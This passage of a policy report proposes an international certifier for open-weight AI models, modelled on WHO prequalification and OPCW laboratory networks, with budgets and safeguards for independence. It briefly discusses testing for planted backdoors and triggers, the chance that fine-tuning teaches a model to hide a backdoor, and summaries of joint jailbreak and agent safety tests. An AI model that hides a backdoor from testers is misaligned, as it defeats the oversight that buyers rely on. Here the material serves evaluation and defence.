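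Even here the evidence has limits. The laboratory test in the Vietnamese study misses some cases, and accuracy varies enough between places that WHO advises programs to set their own thresholds. Getting from the first recommendation to the prequalification pilot also took about five years.

Something close to a laboratory test exists for some requirements for general models, such as those on exploits and hijacking, but not for political slant. A certifier would therefore do well to start with narrow uses whose results can be checked, such as sorting staff email in Portuguese, and avoid broad claims about a model's character.

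The certifying body could also borrow WHO's idea of comparing a product with current practice. A ministry may not know whether to accept security flaws in 8% of a model's programs. It could more easily use a result showing that the model's programs had flaws at a rate no more than 2 percentage points higher than its current contractors' programs. The ministry would still have to choose the margin, and its contractors might write poor code, but the comparison would concern a decision it faces.

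### Who would insist on an AI certificate

Tuberculosis software already has organized buyers. In July 2026 the Global Drug Facility, which had been slow to act on the bad tablets, invited suppliers to apply for preselection. Suppliers must meet its quality requirements before they can bid for contracts, according to i+solutions' *Diagnostics, Medical Devices and Laboratory Supplies Procurement Notices* (2026). The same month, the Clinton Health Access Initiative (CHAI) and Unitaid announced lower prices for two of the six products WHO had approved. The new price for public and nonprofit buyers in 138 countries is $2,500 to $2,850 a year per X-ray machine, down from $7,000 to $12,000 (CHAI 2026).

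The developer of a general open model is harder to influence this way because anyone can download the weights for free. When a ministry decides not to download Kimi, Moonshot doesn't lose a sale as Cipla did while its tablets were off the list. The ministry pays the companies that adapt, install and host the model, so buyers would have to put the condition in those companies' contracts. The contracts would require them to start from a model whose hash is on the certifier's list and to have the finished service tested. This would pressure developers only indirectly, if suppliers stopped choosing their models.

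Development banks seem best placed to play the Global Fund's role, since they finance government projects in many countries and could attach the same condition to each one. The World Bank also has relevant experience from the talks that led to prequalification. Groups of health or finance ministries could also pool their purchases. None of them would have as much power over the market as the Global Fund has over its own, because companies and private users can run open models without public money. These companies and users might still follow the list of certified models, as many countries now follow WHO's list when they buy medicines with their own money.

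The buyers would have to decide which other approvals to accept. The Global Fund accepts a stringent regulator's approval in place of WHO's. If an AI fund accepted American and Chinese government approvals, developers would have little reason to approach a neutral certifier, and the buyers would again be relying on those two governments. If the fund accepted neither, either government might set up its own list for the projects it finances, as the United States did for HIV drugs. WHO's list survived the American one because the Global Fund and the UN agencies kept using it, so an AI certifier would need commitments from several buyers before it opened.

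### Delisting a model that nobody can recall

Buyers could stop ordering Cipla's tablets, so Cipla had good reason to repeat its studies. Delisting an open model would have a weaker effect. Copies already in use would keep running, and the developer might have replaced the model long ago and might not want to repair it. The certifier could stop new purchases only where buyers had agreed to follow its list.

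Contracts could extend its reach to services already in use. A ministry could require its supplier to report a delisting within a day and move to another model within an agreed time. The certifier could also let operators register the hashes of the files they run and the certified model each file came from, so that it could warn them directly. Registration would be voluntary, so the warnings would not reach anyone who had downloaded a copy without registering it.

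The notice has to state why the model came off the list, because users need to respond differently to each reason:

| Reason | What the certifier has learned | What a user should do |
|---|---|---|
| The tests were unreliable, perhaps because questions leaked | Nothing new about the model | Avoid new uses until someone has retested it |
| A new test found a high failure rate | The model is unsuitable for some uses | Restrict those uses or add outside protections |
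| Testers found a backdoor | Anyone who knows the trigger can exploit it | Disconnect the model from email and other tools at once |
| The certificate has expired | The evidence is old | Ask for new tests before the next purchase |

WHO delisted Cipla's tablets without finding them defective, but people still treated them as if it had. A certifier of AI models could reduce such confusion by calling a removal without a confirmed fault a "suspension" and reserving "delisting" for confirmed faults.

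Supply should be disrupted less than it was in 2004. UNICEF needed new shipments of tablets, but a hospital that already has a model can keep using it while it judges whether the fault matters. Replacing the model would still take work, because the supplier would have to repeat the fine-tuning and testing on another one. WHO had listed a replacement for one of Cipla's tablets by July. An AI certifier should try to keep at least two models listed for each common use, preferably from different developers, so that the discovery of one fault doesn't leave buyers without an alternative.

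Open weights also let outsiders attempt a repair. If Moonshot ignored a fault in an old Kimi model, a university or hosting company could fine-tune the model and submit the result under a new hash. The certifier would need to rerun the full set of tests, because the repair might damage other behavior or teach the model to hide a backdoor instead of removing it. The faulty file's hash should stay in the public record with the reason for its removal, since people may keep downloading copies for years.

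## Technical capacity: people, computing power and a network of laboratories

Every test and retest takes people and computers, and a certifier that is short of either will fall behind the developers. In 2022 Rethink Priorities estimated that WHO's prequalification program cost $30 million to $40 million a year and employed 55 to 65 people in its product teams, plus an unknown number of inspectors. The vaccine and medicine teams had 15 to 20 people each. They can be this small because manufacturers pay for the studies and WHO mostly checks the results. WHO's target for a full assessment is 270 days. An AI certifier would have to run most of the tests itself and finish within weeks.

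Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) works at that speed. It and CAISI published their hacking tests of Kimi K3 in the same month Moonshot released the model. In 2025 UK AISI reported having more than 100 technical staff and a budget of £66 million (about $90 million) a year. That budget also pays for research and for tests of unreleased closed models, which a certifier of open models wouldn't need.

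*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits the institute with attracting top technical people despite paying less than private companies. The institute also gives away Inspect, its software for running evaluations, which several other national institutes already use. A new certifier could start with Inspect instead of writing its own software.

### A rough budget

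Suppose the certifier takes on 20 new models a year and wants to finish the basic tests of each within six weeks. Because 20 is a small share of all open models, it would choose the ones that governments and hospitals are most likely to use.

Sixteen chips with 288 gigabytes of memory each hold 4.6 terabytes, enough for the 3 terabytes of Kimi K3.1 Pro and its working memory. Hacking tests use the most computation, because an agent may work on one task for hours. If the certifier sets 40 tasks, allows ten attempts at each and limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the model can use up to

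40 × 10 × 2.5 million = 1 billion tokens

Allow for 20 sets of tests of this size per model, or 20 billion tokens. If the 16 chips process 10,000 tokens a second, this takes 23 days. Twenty models would then need about 460 days of work a year from a group of 16 chips. Eight such groups, or 128 chips, would leave plenty of time for automated graders, backdoor searches and retests. At $4 an hour for each chip, they would cost

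128 × 8,760 × $4 ≈ $4.5 million a year

Planting backdoors in a model for blind trials could take more than 128 chips. Fine-tuning all the weights of a 3-trillion-parameter model usually takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, or 48 terabytes, and 128 chips hold only 37. The certifier could rent extra chips for a few weeks or use a method that needs less memory because it trains only a small set of added weights.

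These are modest amounts of computing power. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) reports that Jupiter, a public supercomputer in Germany, has 24,000 chips. The certifier would need about half a percent of them. Testing a leading model takes far less computing power than training one. The certifier would still depend on American chips. It would also need machines cut off from the internet, to keep its test questions secret and to contain models that can write exploits.

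Testing in many languages takes more labor. Suppose two speakers per language, across 20 languages, each check 1,000 answers from every model, at three minutes an answer. The checking would take 2,000 hours per model, or 40,000 hours a year for 20 models, which is about 25 full-time jobs. At $40 an hour, it would cost $1.6 million a year. Writing 1,000 new prompts a year in each language, at $45 a prompt, would add $0.9 million.

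| Item | Assumption | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators who build and run tests | 30 people | $6.0 million |
| Security specialists | 20 people | $4.0 million |
| Biologists, chemists, health experts and statisticians | 16 people | $3.2 million |
| Computer operations and security | 10 people | $2.0 million |
| Certificate decisions, records and follow-up | 16 people | $3.2 million |
| Language coordinators, managers and administrators | 18 people | $3.6 million |
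| Speakers of 20 languages | Paid by the hour or prompt | $2.5 million |
| Computing | 128 chips | $4.5 million |
| Reruns and blind trials by outside laboratories | Lump sum | $5.0 million |
| Premises, audits and travel | Lump sum | $2.0 million |
| Total | 110 staff | $36.0 million |

The table assumes that each employee costs $200,000 a year, including benefits and overheads. This is the least certain figure in the budget, because AI companies pay good evaluators much more. If the 50 evaluators and security specialists cost twice as much, the total rises to $46 million. Britain's total spending comes to as much as $900,000 a year for each member of its technical staff. At that rate, a certifier with 66 testers and scientists would cost nearly $60 million. A total between $35 million and $60 million seems a fair guess.

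A group of middle-sized countries could afford that. Finding the 50 evaluators and security specialists would be harder. Abecassis and colleagues are optimistic about talent because 87 of the 100 most cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. But that figure includes people who left their home countries for American companies and may not want to return. Highly cited researchers are also not necessarily good at security tests such as breaking into a simulated hospital network.

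### How the OPCW chooses its laboratories

The certifier wouldn't have to employ all these people in one place. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which monitors the international ban on those weapons, relies on a network of national laboratories. When its inspectors bring back a sample, the OPCW's own laboratory in the Netherlands gives it a new code and sends it to laboratories in different countries, along with blank and control samples. The organization does not reveal which laboratories worked on a case, according to OPCW's *Designated Laboratories*.

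To become "designated", a laboratory needs outside accreditation of its quality system and good results in the OPCW's proficiency tests. For each test, one experienced laboratory adds chemicals to samples of soil or another material, and another helps evaluate the answers. Participants receive six samples, some of them blanks or controls, and have 15 days to identify the added chemicals and report the supporting data, according to the head of Türkiye's designated laboratory (Bekiroğlu Ataş, 2024, *Operational Requirements, Criteria and Analysis Strategy for an OPCW-Designated Laboratory*).

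| Grade | Result |
|---|---|
| A | Identified every added chemical, with sufficient data |
| B | Missed one |
| C | Found more than it missed |
| D | Found less than half |
| F | Reported a chemical that wasn't there, or reported late |

A laboratory normally has to take a test at least once a year, and its last three grades must be three A's, or two A's and a B. If each test contains seven chemicals, the laboratory can miss only one of the 21 across three tests.

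In the test that ended in March 2026, the OPCW gave an A to 12 of the 25 regular participants (OPCW, 2026). They included laboratories from China, Russia, Iran, Pakistan, India, Singapore, Britain and the United States. Their chemists found the same seven substances, even though their governments agree on little about chemical weapons. Reruns of an AI test would be most convincing if they came from laboratories whose governments disagree as much as these do.

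The previous test went much worse. OPCW (2025) reported that only two of 17 regular participants, from Australia and Türkiye, earned an A, though many of the strongest laboratories did not take part. An Algerian police laboratory correctly identified six of the seven chemicals but also reported one that wasn't there, so it got an F. The OPCW has good reason to be this strict, since a false positive could lead to an accusation that a country used chemical weapons.

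Laboratories can also lose their status. OPCW's *Status of Laboratories Designated for the Analysis of Authentic Environmental Samples* (2026) lists 29 laboratories in 24 countries, four of them temporarily suspended. Judging by the grades in the same document, the four are in India, Japan, Poland and Romania. A suspended laboratory receives no real samples. Any laboratory that makes an error must explain the cause and what it has done about it before taking another test.

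None of the 29 laboratories is in Africa. Nigeria and South Africa each got a B in the March results, so they are close to the standard. Kenya and Tanzania took part without a grade. Kenya's laboratory identified three chemicals with sufficient data, and Tanzania's identified none. The OPCW pairs weaker laboratories with stronger ones for training and staff exchanges, but progress can be slow. Türkiye's laboratory, for example, began taking the tests in 2017 and won designation in 2024.

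An AI certifier could turn the blind trials for backdoors into a proficiency test by sending every laboratory the same altered and untouched copies of a small open model and setting a deadline. It should also copy the rule that a false positive earns an F, because a laboratory that wrongly reported a backdoor in a Chinese or American model could start a diplomatic quarrel.

The OPCW's pass mark would be far too high for hidden behavior, however. The best tool in the *AuditBench* experiments found what the researchers had planted in 58% of runs. If a laboratory did equally well on seven independent cases, its chance of finding all seven would be

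0.58⁷ ≈ 0.02

or about 2%. Hardly any laboratory would ever get an A. The first tests should therefore cover tasks with clearer answers, such as matching hashes, measuring how often a model obeys hijackers, and finding triggers that consist of a fixed phrase. For a failure rate, the certifier could establish the true figure with a very large test and check whether each laboratory's confidence interval contains it. It would also have to limit the width of the interval, or a laboratory could pass by reporting that the rate lies between 0 and 100%.

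### Joint tests by the AI safety institutes

Government AI institutes have already tried working together. Nine countries and the EU belonged to the international network of AI safety institutes, which published three joint exercises between November 2024 and July 2025. The United States, Britain and Singapore ran the first as a pilot.

Singapore led the language part of the second exercise. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how the institutes tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. They translated more than 6,000 prompts about crime, privacy, copyright and jailbreaks. An AI model graded the answers, and speakers of each language then checked its grades. The speakers judged 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. Protections were generally slightly weaker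 outside English, except on privacy, where English did worse than other languages.

The AI grader and the speakers disagreed on 18.9% of answers in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin. In four of the ten languages, the rate was 5% or less. Most often, they disagreed because the model gave a warning followed by harmful help, and the grader took account only of the warning. In one example, a user had a lock of hair from a named person and asked whether it could be used for a DNA test. The model explained what the test would require and recommended getting legal advice. The grader accepted this as factual, but the human annotator thought the detail encouraged the user to go ahead.

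Human graders in different countries would disagree about the answers to some of the prompts. Annotators at Canada's institute judged the Cantonese answers by the laws and customs that apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. A prompt meant to test copyright violations asked about T. S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land*, which has been out of copyright in Canada since 2016 but is still protected in Britain. A British laboratory could therefore mark the same answer differently without either laboratory making a mistake. The certifier would have to specify whose law applies before sending out the prompts.

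The third exercise tested agents, which use tools to carry out tasks. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* describes two parts, the first led by Singapore. In that part, the institutes tested whether agents would leak sensitive information or assist fraud, using about 1,500 tasks in nine languages. The safer of the two models passed no more than about 57% of the tasks in any language. Two AI graders disagreed with human annotators in about 23% and 28% of cases, so automated grading was considerably less reliable for agents than for ordinary answers.

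In the second part, Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran hacking tests on two open models. They agreed on common settings and then changed them to see what mattered:

- A higher temperature (more random word choices) reduced one model's accuracy and barely affected the other's.
- Doubling the limit of 2.5 million tokens produced almost no additional successes.
- The models ran into faults in the simulated computers on 13 to 40% of the tasks they failed. A better model could probably have worked around the faults.

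The last result matters for a network of laboratories because two of them could report different hacking abilities for the same model file if only one had repaired its simulated computers. The certifier should distribute the whole test environment, with its own hash, and have someone confirm that every task is solvable.

These exercises give little direct evidence of how closely laboratories agree, because Singapore ran the tests for all ten languages in the second exercise. Only Japan and Australia repeated parts of the tests, in Japanese and Mandarin, with slightly different computing setups. Most results came from a single run with few annotators per language. The institutes were mainly trying to improve their methods. A certifier would need a trial in which every laboratory tests the same file separately.

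### Who runs the tests

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026) examines what each of the ten institutes did in the three exercises. The institutes that led an exercise also ran the models and built the tools for analyzing the results. Kenya wrote new tasks about fraud and phishing for the third exercise, but according to the public record, the lead institute ran them. Canada, a wealthy country, has no documented model runs either, so a lack of money can't fully explain the division of work. The records don't show whether Kenya and Canada wanted a larger role.

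The automated graders in the agent exercise were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. India had no institute in the exercises, although the organizers tested two of its languages. Adan and colleagues point out that the people best placed to notice such errors had the least control over the graders. They can't show that this caused the errors, but giving those people more control would be a sensible precaution.

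Newer results also show why a certifier needs speakers of the languages it tests. *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) gave models 670 prompts in each of four languages and scored the safety of their answers from 0 to 1. Qwen3-235B, an open Chinese model, scored 0.67 in English and about 0.58 in the other three languages (calculated from its four-language average of 0.60). DeepSeek V3.2 scored lower in English, at 0.49, than in the others, at about 0.53. Another AI model graded all the answers, so without speakers to check a sample, nobody can tell how much of these differences came from the grader.

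### What qualifies an outside evaluator

The European Commission is developing a way to score the outside evaluators that developers hire under the EU's AI law. Under the proposal, an evaluator would need knowledge of the risk in question, skill in testing models, and freedom from the developer's managerial, financial or operational influence. The Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports on a July 2026 workshop where experts from 19 organizations discussed the proposal. Their feedback was mostly positive, but they suggested clearer criteria for scoring financial and management independence. The Commission says its views may change as the field develops.

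The criteria for choosing the workshop's participants suggest what experience the European Commission considers relevant. Its *Call for participants* (2026) mentions red teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its faults; uplift studies, which measure how much a model helps people do something dangerous; and evaluations that examine a model's internal workings.

A list of past projects is weaker evidence of skill than a recent proficiency test. The OPCW also requires accreditation, but an accredited laboratory still loses its status if it repeatedly fails to detect chemicals in these tests. An AI certifier could use the Commission's criteria to decide which laboratories may take its test, and the results to decide which ones may work on certificates. The Commission defines independence only in relation to the developer, so a non-aligned body would have to add independence from governments.

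### Capacity outside the two powers

Several countries could contribute to a network now, though few could run all the tests alone:

| Participant | What it could bring | What it lacks or has yet to show |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Led tests of both languages and agents, with its own test software | Speakers of many of the languages, whom partners supplied |
| EU and France | Ran agent tests; Europe has large public computers | A mandate to test models for buyers elsewhere |
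| Japan | Repeated the Japanese tests independently | Experience of leading a joint exercise |
| South Korea | Ran variations of the agent tests | Experience of leading a joint exercise |
| Canada | Language experts; analyzed hacking attempts | Any documented model runs in the exercises |
| Kenya | Wrote fraud tasks and checked Kiswahili | Its own computing power |
| India | Many engineers and languages; two designated chemical laboratories, one apparently suspended | A record in the joint exercises |
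| Brazil | Portuguese speakers; a designated chemical laboratory | A record in the joint exercises, whose last two left out Portuguese |

The chemical laboratories in India and Brazil have no AI expertise, but they show that both countries can maintain a laboratory that undergoes regular outside tests. For AI, both countries could start by testing models in the languages that the institutes' network has covered badly or not at all.

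Africa mainly lacks institutions that last longer than one project. Adan and colleagues reviewed 12 African evaluation projects and found that all depended on temporary grants, credits or partnerships. None combined a permanent team, dedicated computers and a mandate of several years. Kenya's institute has the team and the mandate. At $4 an hour per chip, 16 chips for it would cost about $560,000 a year, less than 2% of the $36 million budget. The certifier should guarantee the chips for several years and let the institute choose some of its own tests, because a laboratory that could lose its computers after an unwelcome result would have a reason not to publish it.

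## Independence from Washington and Beijing: money, leadership, suppliers and industry

Governments and companies can put the same kind of pressure on the certifier as a whole. A government that can't disprove a test result can still stop paying its dues, organize the removal of the director or cut off the certifier's access to computers. A developer can hire evaluators with a reputation for leniency. Most of the cases below involve the United States, which has long been the largest contributor to international bodies and supplies much of their technology. China would have similar leverage over a certifier whose members rely on Chinese models.

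### Donors and fees

In 2013 WHO spent about $15 million a year on prequalifying medicines, and two donors, the Gates Foundation and Unitaid, supplied 80 to 90% of it. 't Hoen and colleagues don't report that either donor tried to change an assessment, but they worry that donors influence which products get assessed. Unitaid's mandate covers HIV, tuberculosis and malaria, so insulin had no comparable sponsor. Similarly, an AI certifier with one rich donor could test every model for dangerous biology and never test any in Swahili.

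WHO introduced fees for manufacturers to make the program's finances more secure, but 't Hoen and colleagues ask whether the fees might threaten its independence. For a medical device, WHO's *Prequalification Procedure and Fees* lists a 2026 fee of $18,700 for a full assessment, plus $4,400 a year per product. The assessment fee poses little threat, since a manufacturer owes it whether or not the product passes. The annual fee gives WHO a slight reason to keep products on its list. After a little over four years, a listed device has brought in more from annual fees than from its assessment. No single product matters much at these prices, but a program that depended on annual fees would lose income with every delisting.

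Developers who give their weights away would have little reason to pay a certifier, and buyers would be suspicious if they did. The companies that adapt and host models are a better source of fees, because they need certificates for their own versions. If 200 of them a year paid $20,000 each, the certifier would collect $4 million, or 11% of the $36 million budget estimated earlier. It should charge the same fee whether it grants or refuses a certificate, and nothing for staying on the list.

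### When a large contributor stops paying

In January 2025, President Trump ordered the United States to leave WHO, and the withdrawal took effect a year later. The United States had supplied about a sixth of WHO's money, and it left without paying roughly $260 million in dues. WHO cut its planned budget for 2026 and 2027 by about a fifth.

The department that runs prequalification lost 35 experienced staff in 2025, according to WHO's *Department of Regulation and Prequalification* (2026). Its director blames "major disruptive decisions" at the start of the year, without naming a country. Britain and other donors were cutting aid at the same time, so the American exit was probably not the only cause. The department still prequalified 29 finished medicines that year. The 12 co-funders it thanks include the European Commission, Japan, South Korea and the Global Fund, but not the American or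 Chinese government.

The American complaints were mainly about how WHO had handled the pandemic and had nothing to do with prequalified medicines. A certifier inside a large UN agency could likewise lose staff because of a dispute unrelated to its work, so it should have its own budget and bank account.

The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA), which oversees drug testing in sport, lost American funding over its handling of a Chinese doping case. Twenty-three Chinese swimmers tested positive for a banned heart drug in early 2021. China's anti-doping agency blamed contamination in a hotel kitchen, and WADA accepted this without telling the public. Journalists revealed the case in 2024. A Swiss prosecutor, whom WADA had chosen to review its conduct, found that WADA had not favored China and called its decision not to appeal reasonable. American officials still withheld their 2024 dues of about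 $3.6 million.

WADA could carry on without the American contribution because it was only about 6% of the budget, although no other government paid more. Half of WADA's money comes from the Olympic movement. Its rules also barred American representatives from its board until the United States paid. But the Americans had a fair complaint about secrecy, and critics had reason to doubt a reviewer WADA had picked itself. A certifier should let any member demand an outside review, with an independent panel choosing the reviewer, so that a government with a legitimate grievance can get a hearing without withholding money.

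### Dues, caps and endowments

Assessed contributions, the dues that members owe under an agreed formula, are better than voluntary grants because a donor can't earmark them for a favorite project. But nobody can force a government to pay, and the usual formula would suit a non-aligned body badly because it relies heavily on the United States and China. Under the UN's scale for 2025 to 2027, the United States owes 22% of the regular budget and China 20%. If the certifier used that scale, the two countries would pay about $15 million of its $36 million budget.

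A 10% cap on any one contributor's share would limit the certifier's loss to $7.2 million a year if the United States and China both left. A reserve equal to one year's budget could cover that loss for five years. Under the cap, the other members would have to pay more from the start, and some might refuse. The cap would also offer little protection if a power's allies left with it. If the United States left with five allies that each paid 8%, the certifier would lose half its income, and the reserve would last two years.

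| Source of money | How somebody could use it as leverage | Protection | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessed contributions | Refuse to pay | A 10% cap, a reserve, and loss of the board seat until the member pays | Several members may leave together |
| Voluntary grants | Pay only for convenient tests | Accept only money without conditions, under the same cap | Donors may give less |
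| Fees from suppliers | Threaten to take their business elsewhere | Fixed prices and buyers who accept no other certificate | Small suppliers may not be able to afford them |
| Endowment | Freeze the investments | Hold them in several countries and currencies | It takes a very large gift |

An endowment gives the most independence because the donor has already parted with the money. If the certifier spent 4% of it a year, it would need

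$36 million / 0.04 = $900 million

to cover the whole budget, which no group of middle-sized countries is likely to hand over at once. An endowment of about $240 million would pay for the computers, the people who run them, and the staff who decide on certificates and keep the records. Existing certificates would then stay up to date even if every member stopped paying.

But an organization that nobody can defund can also ignore its critics, and members would lose a way to punish bad work. Capped dues with a large reserve seem the better way to start. Members could add an endowment after outside reviewers have judged the first few years of certificates.

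### The removal of the OPCW's director

In April 2002 the members of the OPCW, the chemical weapons organization, voted 48 to 7, with 43 abstentions, to dismiss their director-general, the Brazilian diplomat José Bustani. They had reappointed him unanimously in 2000, and his term had about three years left. The United States, which paid 22% of the organization's budget, accused him of mismanagement. His supporters thought the real reason was his effort to bring Iraq into the chemical weapons treaty, which could have sent OPCW inspectors there while Washington was making its case against Iraq.

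Bustani took his case to the International Labour Organization's Administrative Tribunal, which hears employment disputes at many international bodies. He argued that "lack of confidence" was too vague a reason and that the members had bowed to political pressure, according to the copy of the ruling on Migalhas, a Brazilian legal news site. In *Judgment No. 2232*, from July 2003, the judges found that the members had acted at "the insistent request of the United States". They set the dismissal aside because officials whom governments can remove at will are open to political pressure.

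Bustani received compensation, but by then an Argentine diplomat had been running the OPCW for a year. The ruling was also legally unusual. *Casenote*, a journal article on the case, points out that the ruling purported to overturn a decision by the organization's full membership, and that the head of such a body is more than an ordinary employee.

A fixed term therefore didn't protect Bustani, and the tribunal ruled too late to help the organization. A certifier's founding treaty could allow its leader to be removed only for misconduct or incapacity, and require an independent panel to hear the charges before any vote. It could also require two-thirds of all members to approve the removal. Bustani's opponents won 87% of the votes for or against, but they were fewer than half of the members who took part. Under the stricter rule, the 43 abstentions would have had the same effect as votes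 to keep him.

The director should also serve a single term of perhaps seven years, so that they never have to court Washington or Beijing for reappointment. Britain's Huawei evaluators and the IAEA's inspectors had to leave the final political decision to governments, but a certifier can partly avoid this. Its member states could set the budget and the general rules, while an expert panel decides on each certificate. A government would then gain much less by replacing the director.

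### Sanctions on the International Criminal Court

The United States has also pressured officials of an international body it doesn't belong to. In November 2024 the International Criminal Court issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister. In February 2025 Trump authorized sanctions on the court's officials, starting with its chief prosecutor, Karim Khan, and the government later added judges and both deputy prosecutors. American companies and citizens generally may not provide services to anyone under these sanctions.

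The Associated Press reported in May 2025 that Khan had lost access to his Microsoft email and that his bank accounts in Britain were blocked. American employees of the court had learned they might face arrest if they went home. Microsoft said it had never suspended its services to the court as a whole, which suggests the disruption was narrower than some headlines implied. But the court could not be sure those services would continue, and later in 2025 it decided to replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, an open-source package from Germany.

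A test of a language model is less provocative than an arrest warrant, so sanctions on a certifier are not especially likely. But they would do a lot of damage, because the evaluators would need bank accounts and plane tickets, and some of the best candidates would be American. The host country could promise banking and legal protection. The EU forbids European companies to comply with certain American sanctions, but after the United States restored sanctions on Iran in 2018, many of those companies left Iran anyway because they didn't want to lose American customers.

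The more practical protection is to depend on fewer American services from the start. The certifier can run its email, records and test software on its own machines. It should also train deputies from several countries to take over if sanctions make it hard for a colleague to work.

### American chips

The certifier's computing power is harder to replace. If it rented its 128 chips from an American cloud company, the US government could order the company to cut it off. Buying the chips and their servers might cost $8 million, less than two years' rent. A government can't easily switch off machines that the certifier keeps in its own building, although the certifier would still need spare parts and software updates. American lawmakers have proposed that exported chips report their location, which could make even owned chips less secure.

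Chinese chips could serve as a backup. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) reports that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said it takes four Huawei chips to match one from Nvidia. By that ratio, the certifier would need about 64 Huawei chips to replace one of its eight groups of 16 Nvidia chips. One group can run the basic tests on about 16 models a year, so this backup would keep most of the work going if the Americans cut off everything else. The ratio is rough, however, and Huawei can't make enough chips to meet demand.

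Using both American and Chinese chips would also let the certifier check its tests. If a model failed on American hardware and passed on Chinese hardware, the certifier would know that something was wrong with its setup. It couldn't fully trust either supplier, but both are unlikely to cut it off at the same time.

### Chinese models

China's leverage comes from its open models, which the government tolerates because they serve its interests. Cheung and Wang explain that open releases let developers abroad improve Chinese models, help Chinese chipmakers adapt their products to those models, and win users in poorer countries. Zhang Huibin, a Chinese law professor, describes the strategy as "using technology to carry rules", meaning that countries that adopt the models will also accept Chinese technical standards.

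This policy could change. At a round table convened by a Chinese court in May 2026, the legal scholar Chen Bing proposed three tiers of control:

| Type of technology | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|
| Basic and general-purpose | Companies register it with the government and release it |
| Strategic and frontier | Companies need a security assessment and face export controls |
| Core to national security | Companies don't release it, or do so only within strict limits |

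None of this was law by August, but the commerce ministry had already met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limits on the most advanced models. In October it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reported that the draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases and offers simplified licensing for open-source exports. The weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro would therefore remain available, but its successor might need a license.

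The Chinese government could use such a license to pressure the certifier, for example by hinting that the next model would not be released abroad if the last one got a bad result. Chinese companies would lose foreign users if the government carried out the threat. Li Zixuan, a product director at Z.ai, has said that the company can reach American customers only by releasing its weights, because they won't accept its hosted service. Still, a certifier whose members all relied on cheap Chinese models might hesitate to fail one.

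The United States could also restrict access. Cheung and Wang note that by July people in Washington were discussing a ban on open models from certain countries. Hugging Face is an American company. The certifier should therefore keep its own copy of every file it tests and, where the license allows, let members download it. Twenty models the size of Kimi K3.1 Pro take up 60 terabytes, which fits on a handful of hard disks, and members could store further copies on several continents. Listing at least two models for each common use would also help, provided one of them isn't Chinese.

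### Developers who choose their own evaluators

In September 2026 six American companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a voluntary accord with the White House. They agreed to work with "independent auditors" to assess whether their systems behave as intended, according to *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026). In December the companies promised to hire the auditors by the end of the month. Stan (2026) pointed out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that nothing specifies when the auditors must finish.

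The accord also does not define independence. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complains that it has no rules on auditors' qualifications or conflicts of interest, so an auditor could agree to a narrow scope, or assess controls it had helped to design, and still issue a favorable report. Desai runs a company that sells such audits and would benefit from stricter rules, but the accord does lack them. A similar 2021 New York City law required audits of AI hiring tools, but it seems to have covered too little to change how employers behave, according to the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026).

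When a company picks and pays its auditor, the auditor has a reason to be lenient even if nobody asks for it, because a harsh auditor may not be hired again. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes an American clearinghouse to remove this incentive. It would accredit auditors, collect fees from companies that opted in, and assign auditors to those companies. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* suggests a similar arrangement under an independent nonprofit, with written criteria for who may assess a model and which methods they may use.

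An experiment in India suggests that such an arrangement can work. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan studied industrial plants in Gujarat that had to hire auditors to measure their pollution. Under the normal system, auditors often reported that a plant met the limit when it didn't. For a random half of the plants, the researchers assigned the auditors by lot, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had others repeat some of their measurements. Those auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant met the limit, and their plants later polluted less. The researchers changed several things at once, so it's hard to know which mattered most. Smoke is also easier to measure than a model's refusals.

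The American clearinghouse would be under federal oversight, so it wouldn't reassure a buyer in Jakarta. The Federation warns that recent Supreme Court decisions have left federal agencies more exposed to partisan influence. But the method would suit an international certifier well. The certifier could assign work at random to laboratories that had passed its proficiency test, pay them all at the same rate and have a second laboratory repeat some of the work. Because the weights are public, the developer couldn't retaliate by refusing access.

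### Conflict rules in a small field

Evaluators can have conflicts of interest even when they take no money from developers. METR, an American nonprofit that tests frontier models, says it accepts no funding from the companies that make them. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics still attacked METR over an investigation of an incident involving OpenAI. One of the lead investigators is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation, though METR said he joined after the investigation had ended. An Anthropic employee had also recently moved to METR. Both ties would give anyone who disliked METR's findings an easy way to dismiss them, though neither shows that the findings were wrong.

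More than 100 researchers and others have signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter about evaluators who work inside AI companies. They want evaluators that no frontier company owns or governs, that do no other significant business with such companies, and that accept no payment tied to their findings. A certifier could adopt these conditions, but it would need further rules for individuals, since the letter's minimum rules for organizations would not have prevented the dispute about METR.

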